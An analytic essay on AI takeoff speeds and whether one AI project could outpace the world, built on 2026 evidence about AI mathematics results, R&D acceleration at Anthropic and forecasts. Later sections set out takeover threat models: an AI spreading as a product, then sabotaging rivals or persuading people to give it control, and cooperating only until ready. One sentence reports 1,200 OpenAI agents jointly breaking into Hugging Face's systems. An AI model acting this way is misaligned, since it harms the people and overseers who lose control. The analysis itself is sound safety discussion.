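On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are spread out, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. That is more than the total resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year and the most in any year was four.

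The list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so nobody had to judge which ones matter most. But mentions don't measure difficulty or usefulness. A puzzle that many papers mention because it is easy to state can rank as high as a conjecture that a whole field depends on.

A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim, and a fast enough search might find one. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade, which doesn't support the suspicion that AI's results are mostly counterexamples.

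Counts of solved problems can also include old solutions that someone has just rediscovered. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. The 100 most-discussed problems probably include few such cases, because people would have noticed the earlier solutions.

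The bigger limitation is that the list is finite. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that people are now mining good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion". Anyone can invent a new question, such as what some extremely distant digit of pi is, but very few questions teach mathematicians anything. At 32 problems every six months, the remaining 68 would last about 13 months. After that, progress would depend on how quickly people or AIs could find new problems worth solving. The count therefore shows that AI worked through a backlog much faster than people did, but not that mathematics as a whole will keep moving at that speed.

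### 372 results from one model

OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October, after giving its model about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. The roughly 230 full solutions amount to 6% of the problems OpenAI tried. Ninety of the results concerned problems that AI ranked among the 500 most important in mathematics.

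The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used about as much computing as the successful ones, all 4,000 attempts took about 12,000 hours, which 500 copies running at once could finish in a day. Together they would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution.

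This is evidence against the premise that one AI loses because it starts with a tiny share of the world's research effort. Five hundred copies running for a day are a negligible share of that effort, yet they would have solved problems that mathematicians had left open for years. When an AI is much better than people at a kind of work, its share of the effort is a poor predictor of its share of the results. Many of the 4,000 problems may have had only a few people working on them, but that can't be true of the most famous ones.

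The results also weaken the argument that a research project can't stay small because it needs specialists in many fields. OpenAI's model worked across most broad areas of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised his favourite technique in two of the solutions. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative and thought the two problems "could not be farther apart".

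Sauer's example also shows how much the model relied on other people's work. Sauer had published the technique, and another mathematician had extended it. An AI that has read the whole literature can build on everything the rest of the world has already published, so it only has to outpace new research.

### One AI or many?

Several AI models produced the famous results of 2026, and very different people were using them.

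| Result | AI model | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra | Claude Fable | Levent Alpöge |
| A problem on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Liam Price |
| Attack on the HAWK signature scheme | Claude Mythos Preview | One researcher |
| The 372 results of October | An OpenAI model | OpenAI |
| Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | A non-public Anthropic model | Physical Superintelligence, a start-up |
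| Faster algorithm for minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | Three academics |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Internal Claude models | Levent Alpöge, at Anthropic |

The attack on HAWK is the closest of these cases to the old picture of a lone AI with a tiny team. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one model and one researcher took 60 hours to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the work cost $100,000 in computing and that the model was asked for "genuinely hard findings" instead of easy ones.

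The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture sets a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a start-up's AI system proved it on the third day of a run. The system relied on a model built by Anthropic, which let a small outside company prove the conjecture first.

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem by finding a method for this that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. They used a model that anyone can pay to use, and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", while they verified, simplified and clarified the work.

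In October, a single OpenAI model could probably have beaten human mathematicians working without AI at solving open problems. But no one has come close to outpacing the rest of the world when everyone else's AI is counted. Within seven weeks of OpenAI's release, Anthropic's models had produced the Riemann and Aaronson-Ambainis proofs, and many of the mathematicians AI overtook can now use similar models themselves. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) says a user only has to paste in a link to an open problem, add some encouragement and wait an hour or two.

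However, companies still decide who gets their best models first. The public couldn't use the models behind the Riemann and Aaronson-Ambainis proofs, and the start-up could use one only because Anthropic allowed it. Publishing a proof lets everyone read and build on the theorem, but it doesn't give them the ability to prove the next one. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results.

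A lead in mathematics also falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. One was a slightly faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout engineering, but he didn't expect anyone to put it to practical use soon. He expects the ideas to have practical value eventually, once people understand them or let AI apply them. Cryptography is the main exception, because a proof there can break a working system. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their later findings for this reason.

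### Discovery has not sped up everywhere

Better algorithms matter more than better theorems for an AI trying to improve itself. In August 2026, before the biggest mathematical results, Cunningham and Rush collected public records of discoveries and looked for changes in pace (*How much has discovery accelerated?*, 2026). They work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

The clearest change was in computer security:

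| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to the date shown |
|---|---|---|
| cURL (transfers data) | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL (encrypts connections) | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) |

AI accounts for much of the rise in vulnerabilities discovered at cURL and OpenSSL, though most of the cURL vulnerabilities marked as found with AI were low severity. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose much more slowly. That may change, because attacks often come months or years after a vulnerability becomes public.

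Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration across seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the chess program Stockfish and methods for multiplying matrices. AI made five contributions to the language-model contest, but they accounted for a fairly small share of its progress. Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up.

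These records are the closest public evidence on whether AI can improve the methods behind AI, so their steadiness supports the sceptics. Cunningham and Rush find it somewhat puzzling, since researchers have reported AI beating the best known results on several optimisation problems at trivial cost. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Another is that AI is worse at this kind of discovery.

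AI companies may also be keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret, though they occasionally announce one. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, made an important part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%. This is Engelbart's problem again, because a large improvement to one part of the work makes little difference to the whole. But that was in 2025, and companies can now use much better AI on many more parts of the process.

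Anthropic also limits customers' use of its AI for AI research. Cunningham and Rush quote its documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures that make the model less effective at helping to develop leading language models. If Anthropic's own researchers don't face the same limits, the company is selling its AI for almost everything except the work that would help a rival most. The limits go against Hall's expectation that improvements would be for sale to everyone.

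### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The best public evidence from inside a company is the record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code and reports the result as log-perplexity, where lower numbers mean better predictions.

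OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the later model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and seven times as fast after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. The paper notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about three years at the old pace and five or six months at the new one.

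Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that research is going seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI speeding up research. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described its model of around March 2026 in similar terms. gw thinks METR should have treated this explanation as the default.

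If gw is right, the new pace comes partly from OpenAI clearing a backlog and should slow once it has caught up. It would also be an example of many small improvements arriving as one large jump. Hanson's evidence that innovation comes mostly in small steps is about how people make discoveries, but a company can save up its discoveries and release them together.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the sudden bend is caused by how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The models also don't all split text into pieces the same way, which could make older and newer scores hard to compare.

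Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Most of those gains came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. AI was therefore still improving substantially in the years when OpenAI's loss barely changed, and the seven-fold figure exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up.

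*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published twelve days after OpenAI's curve, shows that Anthropic's loss is also falling over time. The two companies' scores aren't directly comparable, so the curves don't show which company is ahead.

### How much faster is AI research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a more direct measurement. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing, staff and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

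METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many tests of ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI is causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing for another year.

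The data are also consistent with AI having sped up research by less than METR's main figure. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that Anthropic made a one-off jump when it introduced its Mythos models and has since improved 1.63 times as fast as before.

METR couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic removed it, saying the confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning. The removal is still evidence about diffusion, because it shows that Anthropic believes it knows things about speeding up AI research that its rivals don't, and is trying to keep them secret.

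Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.
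2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. If research output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, because they duplicate each other's work, a tenfold gain in speed would let a company with 1,000 researchers do the work of 100,000.

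Other estimates are lower. In a July summary on METR's *Notes* page, Kwa (2026) cited Anthropic's report that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day as before AI, and argued that this implied coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. The estimates measure different things, and the gap between them shows how much of a speed-up in writing code can fail to carry over to producing a better model.

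| What is speeding up at Anthropic | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| Code added per contributor | 8 times |
| Researchers' output, from coding agents alone (Kwa, July) | More than 2 times |
| Researchers' productivity, according to staff | About 12 times |
| Research labour, inferred from overall progress (Cotra) | About 10 times |
| Progress in models' abilities (METR) | 1.9 times |

Cotra's first two steps also imply that it would be hard to go much further by adding labour. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve about 14 to 19 times as fast for overall progress to run ten times as fast. That would require about 200 to 360 times as much labour (the square of the software speedup), even before the easy ideas run out. That much labour might be available if Chan and colleagues are right that a leading developer's existing chips could support millions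 of expert-level AI researchers, though running them would leave fewer chips for experiments.

Doubling its old pace could give a company a growing lead, but only if its rivals don't speed up as well. When METR included models from all developers, it estimated an acceleration of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Either could explain the difference without Anthropic pulling away. Nobody has published a comparable study of another company, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic is gaining on its rivals or keeping up with them.

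### Work that is hard to check

AI's biggest successes are in work where a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. A proof checker accepts a proof or rejects it, and an attack on a piece of software works or fails. Quick checking lets a model try a problem millions of times in training and learn from each result. It also lets people find the few successes among a large number of attempts. OpenAI's October release succeeded on only about one problem in eleven. That rate is excellent when checking is quick, but it would be much less useful in a field where each attempt needs a year of laboratory work.

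In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its abilities. Most of the evidence in METR's study of Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, which limits what it shows about open-ended work.

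The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests more ordinary work by measuring how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in Anthropic's results from November 2026. A model that can help settle famous conjectures therefore still falls short on more than half of these projects, so outpacing mathematicians is poor evidence that AI can outpace everyone.

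But the best score was only 2.5% in October 2025. A sixteen-fold improvement in about a year makes it hard to argue that AI is stuck on open-ended work. The gap between the two kinds of task may be growing because AI is improving even faster on checkable tasks.

Much of biology is also hard to check. Chan and colleagues think advances there may have to rely more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive than feedback from a computer.

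AI research includes work of each kind. A company can test a faster piece of code within minutes and measure a small model's training loss within hours. Finding out whether an idea still works in a full-size model can take a training run of three months or more. Even some of the digital work remains difficult for AI. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. METR researchers found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passed the automatic tests in one well-known benchmark.

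## Could takeoff be fast without a single winner?

In mathematics, progress in 2026 was both very fast and shared between several companies and their customers.

The innovation-race objection concludes that no single AI will outpace the rest of the world. People often take this as a reason to expect a slow takeoff as well, but that requires another premise:

1. No single AI outpaces the rest of the world.
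2. Takeoff is fast only if a single AI outpaces the rest of the world.

Therefore, takeoff is not fast.

The second premise is doubtful, and the reasoning behind the objection counts against it. If the best AI project becomes ten times as capable in a year and still fails to pull ahead, its rivals must have become about ten times as capable too. Diffusion makes it more likely that rivals will keep up.

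Several companies could each have an AI that quickly improves its own software, share nothing, and still reach similar results at about the same time. This is an objection to one way someone could defend the second premise, which is to argue that only a single project can improve quickly. On that argument, an AI that rewrites its own software can work at machine speed, while firms that depend on one another have to wait for contracts, publications and deliveries.

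Common definitions of takeoff make the missing premise easy to overlook. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik calls a takeoff "hard" if a single computer or set of computers rapidly becomes superintelligent on its own, and "soft" if AI transforms society in a more distributed and continuous way. A takeoff that is both distributed and rapid fits neither definition, so an argument against a single winner can look like an argument for a gradual transition. Tomasik suspects it is more useful to ask whether a few developers will control the outcome than how long takeoff will last. If they will, people who want AI to go well should try to influence those developers, and if not, laws and institutions matter more.

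### Hall's 30,000 AI researchers

Hall rejected the idea of a single winner but still expected enormous change. In his Foresight Institute essay, he advised a lone AI to work as an accountant and also made a forecast for a whole community of AIs.

Hall imagines that 30,000 cognitive-science researchers build an AI that can do their jobs, start 30,000 copies of it and resign. Their former salaries pay for the servers. As computing gets cheaper, the same money runs more copies, and the AIs also make their own software more efficient. Hall assumes that hardware and software each improve at the pace of Moore's law, and calculates that there would be about 5 billion human equivalents after ten years.

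That is about 16 times too high on his own assumptions. Moore's law makes chips about 59% better each year. Hall seems to have rounded this to 60%, doubled it to cover hardware and software together, and treated the result as a continuous growth rate of 1.2 a year:

$$30{,}000 \times e^{1.2 \times 10} \approx 4.9 \text{ billion}$$

But 59% is the growth over a whole year, with compounding already included. If hardware and software each double every 18 months, the two together double every nine months:

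$$30{,}000 \times 2^{120/9} \approx 310 \text{ million}$$

The smaller figure is still about 26 times today's 12 million human researchers. At that rate, the AIs would pass 12 million after about six and a half years.

Hall calls his growth rate an upper bound. He expects actual growth to be slower because technologies level off, because the slowest component holds back the rest of a computer, and because a whole field of researchers wouldn't really hand over their salaries. But his other assumptions allow for faster growth. In his calculation for a lone AI, each researcher adds 0.00002 a year to the rate of progress, so twice as many researchers should make progress twice as fast. In the community forecast, the number of researchers grows more than 10,000-fold and the rate of progress stays the same. If each of them really added 0.00002, their number $N$ would follow

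$$\frac{dN}{dt} = 0.00002\,N^2$$

This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, and starting from 30,000 it reaches infinity in 20 months. Hall's steady growth has an exponent of 1, which means ideas get harder to find exactly as fast as the researchers multiply. I wouldn't rely on either version, but the comparison shows his figure isn't an upper limit. He also keeps the AIs' budget fixed at the researchers' old salaries, whereas AI companies have been spending far more on computing every year.

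Hall's forecast is about how fast takeoff would be, and he assumes there is no single winner. A decade is much longer than the overnight takeoff he was arguing against, but it would be a very short time for AI to overtake all human research.

### Trading with people, then without them

Sotala turns Hall's forecast into a takeoff with two stages. At first, AIs do best by trading with people, for instance by ordering manufactured goods. As the number of AIs grows, they can get more of what they need from one another, and much faster. Eventually they trade only among themselves and have little need for people. Sotala says that, depending on how quickly the AI community grows, this may look the same as a single AI taking off.

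The objection could remain correct throughout a fast takeoff. If 1,000 equally capable AI systems together did the work of 310 million researchers, each would do about 0.1% of the world's research, and none would come close to outpacing the rest. If there were still 12 million human researchers, they would together do less than 4%. The rest of the world would keep up with any one AI, but only because other AIs would be doing nearly all the research.

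Hall worried about this too. In a passage from his 2008 paper that Sotala quotes, he writes that communities of AIs could rival or exceed the human race "in relatively short order", and that people couldn't oversee them in real time. He thought a "cultural revolution" could spread through a worldwide network of AIs in minutes.

The second stage can't begin until the AIs can get physical goods without people. One commenter under Sotala's essay argued that slow manufacturing and transport rule out a takeoff lasting minutes or days, and that takeoff might take several decades if progress depends heavily on physical experiments. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest scenarios, but it doesn't make a single winner any less likely, because it applies equally to one AI and to a million.

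Another commenter thought a collective takeoff might prevent a single winner later. The established AIs would already have made the easy improvements, and a new self-improving AI would face rivals as fast as itself, some of which might be policing the network for dangerous newcomers. That seems right about a newcomer starting from nothing, but one of the established AIs could still pull ahead.

### How fast is a "slow" takeoff?

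Christiano took over from Hanson as the best-known defender of gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three at the time of a long debate with Yudkowsky.

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would also be startling. He expects AI to change the world a great deal before it becomes superintelligent, so a slow takeoff means larger effects sooner. World output could double in four years, then in two, then in one. The economy would be eight times as large after seven years, and the takeoff would still count as slow because a four-year doubling came first.

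*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to this use of "slow" and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, which describe the shape of the curve but not its speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of a takeoff that is both smooth and fast. In Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and it becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

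Davidson's model and Christiano's definition are both about the speed of takeoff. Smooth progress makes close rivals more likely, because no project can leave everyone behind in one jump. But a company could still build up a large lead in small steps.

### Taking over without an explosion

Tomasik describes a human-level AI that copies itself across the internet, a scenario that doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He suggests it could spread well by becoming a useful product that many people want to install, which is roughly Hall's advice to sell services on the market. Once it was on enough computers, it could quietly sabotage rival AI projects, break into other systems or persuade people to give it control of important ones. Tomasik finds this more plausible than a rapidly self-improving superintelligence.

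Trade is therefore a poor guarantee of safety. Hall is probably right that an AI gains more from dealing with people than from cutting itself off, but dealing with people would also give it access to their computers. Kosoy similarly suggested in a comment on Sotala's essay that an AI might cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative, perhaps after using charisma and political skill to become a world leader.

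If the objection is right, a small project is less likely to overtake everyone before they can respond. People would probably see dangerous abilities in weaker AIs first. They would also have other AIs of similar strength to help them detect and stop a rogue one.

Other AIs would help us only if they took our side, and copies of the same model might not. For example, 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately broke into Hugging Face's systems together.

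Early warnings help only if there is time to act on them. Ord worries that automating AI research would speed up AI's capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, careful decisions inside companies, or society's understanding of what is happening. Larger jumps between models would also leave no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Both problems arise whether one company takes off or twenty do, and twenty competing companies might find it harder to slow down.

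Having many projects helps more with another of Ord's worries, that one misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Sabotage inside one company's models wouldn't automatically reach another company's unless the second company trained its models on output from the first company's models.

Tomasik also doubts that a balance of power between AIs would last. Human rulers can lose power to rebellions, but an AI could reprogram its subordinates to want to obey it. He therefore expects a single dominant power in the long run, either because one faction wins or because the competitors reach a stable agreement. This is a plausible worry about the distant future, but a weak basis for predicting the first years of a takeoff.

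### Why speed could still favour the leader

Ord argues that speed leads to concentration, because recursive self-improvement widens a leader's advantage over a rival a few months behind.

Ord doesn't model this step, and it fails if the followers' lag shrinks as much as research speeds up.

Fast progress can also produce a small leading group instead of a single winner, because some rivals are much further behind than others. Suppose capability doubles every month, three companies are within two weeks of each other, and everyone else is four months behind the leader. The leader is then at most 1.4 times as capable as the other two companies, but 16 times as capable as everyone else.

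A few companies could end up far ahead of the rest of the world without any one of them outpacing all the others combined. This looks more like the AI industry in 2026 than either a lone winner or a broad advance does. In August, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that about a third of the computing power coming online during the year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection would then be right, but people outside those companies might take little comfort in that, especially if the leaders merged or agreed to act together.

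### What AI researchers think

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They had invited 182 people found through published papers, conference workshops and personal recommendations. The sample wasn't random, and people who already took the subject seriously may have been more likely to accept. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

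Opinion split mainly between researchers at the leading companies, most of whom saw a clear path to automating AI research, and academics, who were more sceptical of explosive growth and more often expected major obstacles. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember the failed promises made about AI. Company researchers said they had watched the progress up close. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

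This disagreement is about speed. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI building better and better AI until the process no longer needs people. That definition applies whether this happens in one project or in many.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, and 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of their reasons concerned speed. In 18 interviews, participants said this automation would amplify other risks, and in 17 they worried that people and institutions wouldn't keep up. Participants raised concentration of power in six interviews. One former company researcher feared that the first to automate AI research would gain permanent control over AI's future development.

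The researchers also discussed whether companies would sell AIs that are good at AI research, which matters a great deal for who wins. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such AIs for themselves, a fifth expected a public release, and the others thought it would depend on the company or the government. (The paper's abstract has a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for their own use.)

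Their reasons closely match the older arguments about trade and secrecy. One participant thought $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries, so a company would lose by selling that computing. Another, at a leading lab, saw "vast incentives" to trade because the labs know so little about any field except AI. Hall made much the same argument in 2009. In three interviews, researchers doubted that companies could keep their advantage even if they tried, because of spies, departing staff and rivals who make the same discoveries.

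The interviews took place before AI's biggest results in mathematics and before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds since.

### Forecasts from November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan) did change his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He then interviewed Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). Two weeks after the first piece, he brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

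| Forecaster | Forecast | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2030 | Speed |
| Erdil | 10 to 20% chance of a software-driven explosion within three years; full automation around 2040 (median) | Speed |
| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of such an explosion | Speed |
| Christiano | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | Mainly speed |

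Patel's main reason is AI's success in mathematics. He argues that AI research suits today's models even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a method that works. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

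Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep the feedback loop going. He thinks it unlikely that AIs will use a fixed supply of chips and data so much more efficiently that about ten years of progress happen in six months. Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even the lower probability is high enough that the world needs a plan.

Christiano's forecast doesn't fit easily with a slow takeoff. World output has never doubled in four years, so if superintelligence arrived within a year and doubled output the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his own definition.

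Christiano also questions who would have the superintelligence, because he doesn't think the leading labs' security is good enough. He worries that if a company built a very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, someone would steal it or its methods would leak. According to Patel's summary, Christiano wants the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

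Theft would make a single winner less likely, as Hanson's argument about leaks implies, but it would also make it harder for the leader to slow down if its models became dangerous. Better security would let the leader be more careful, but would also make it more likely to stay ahead.
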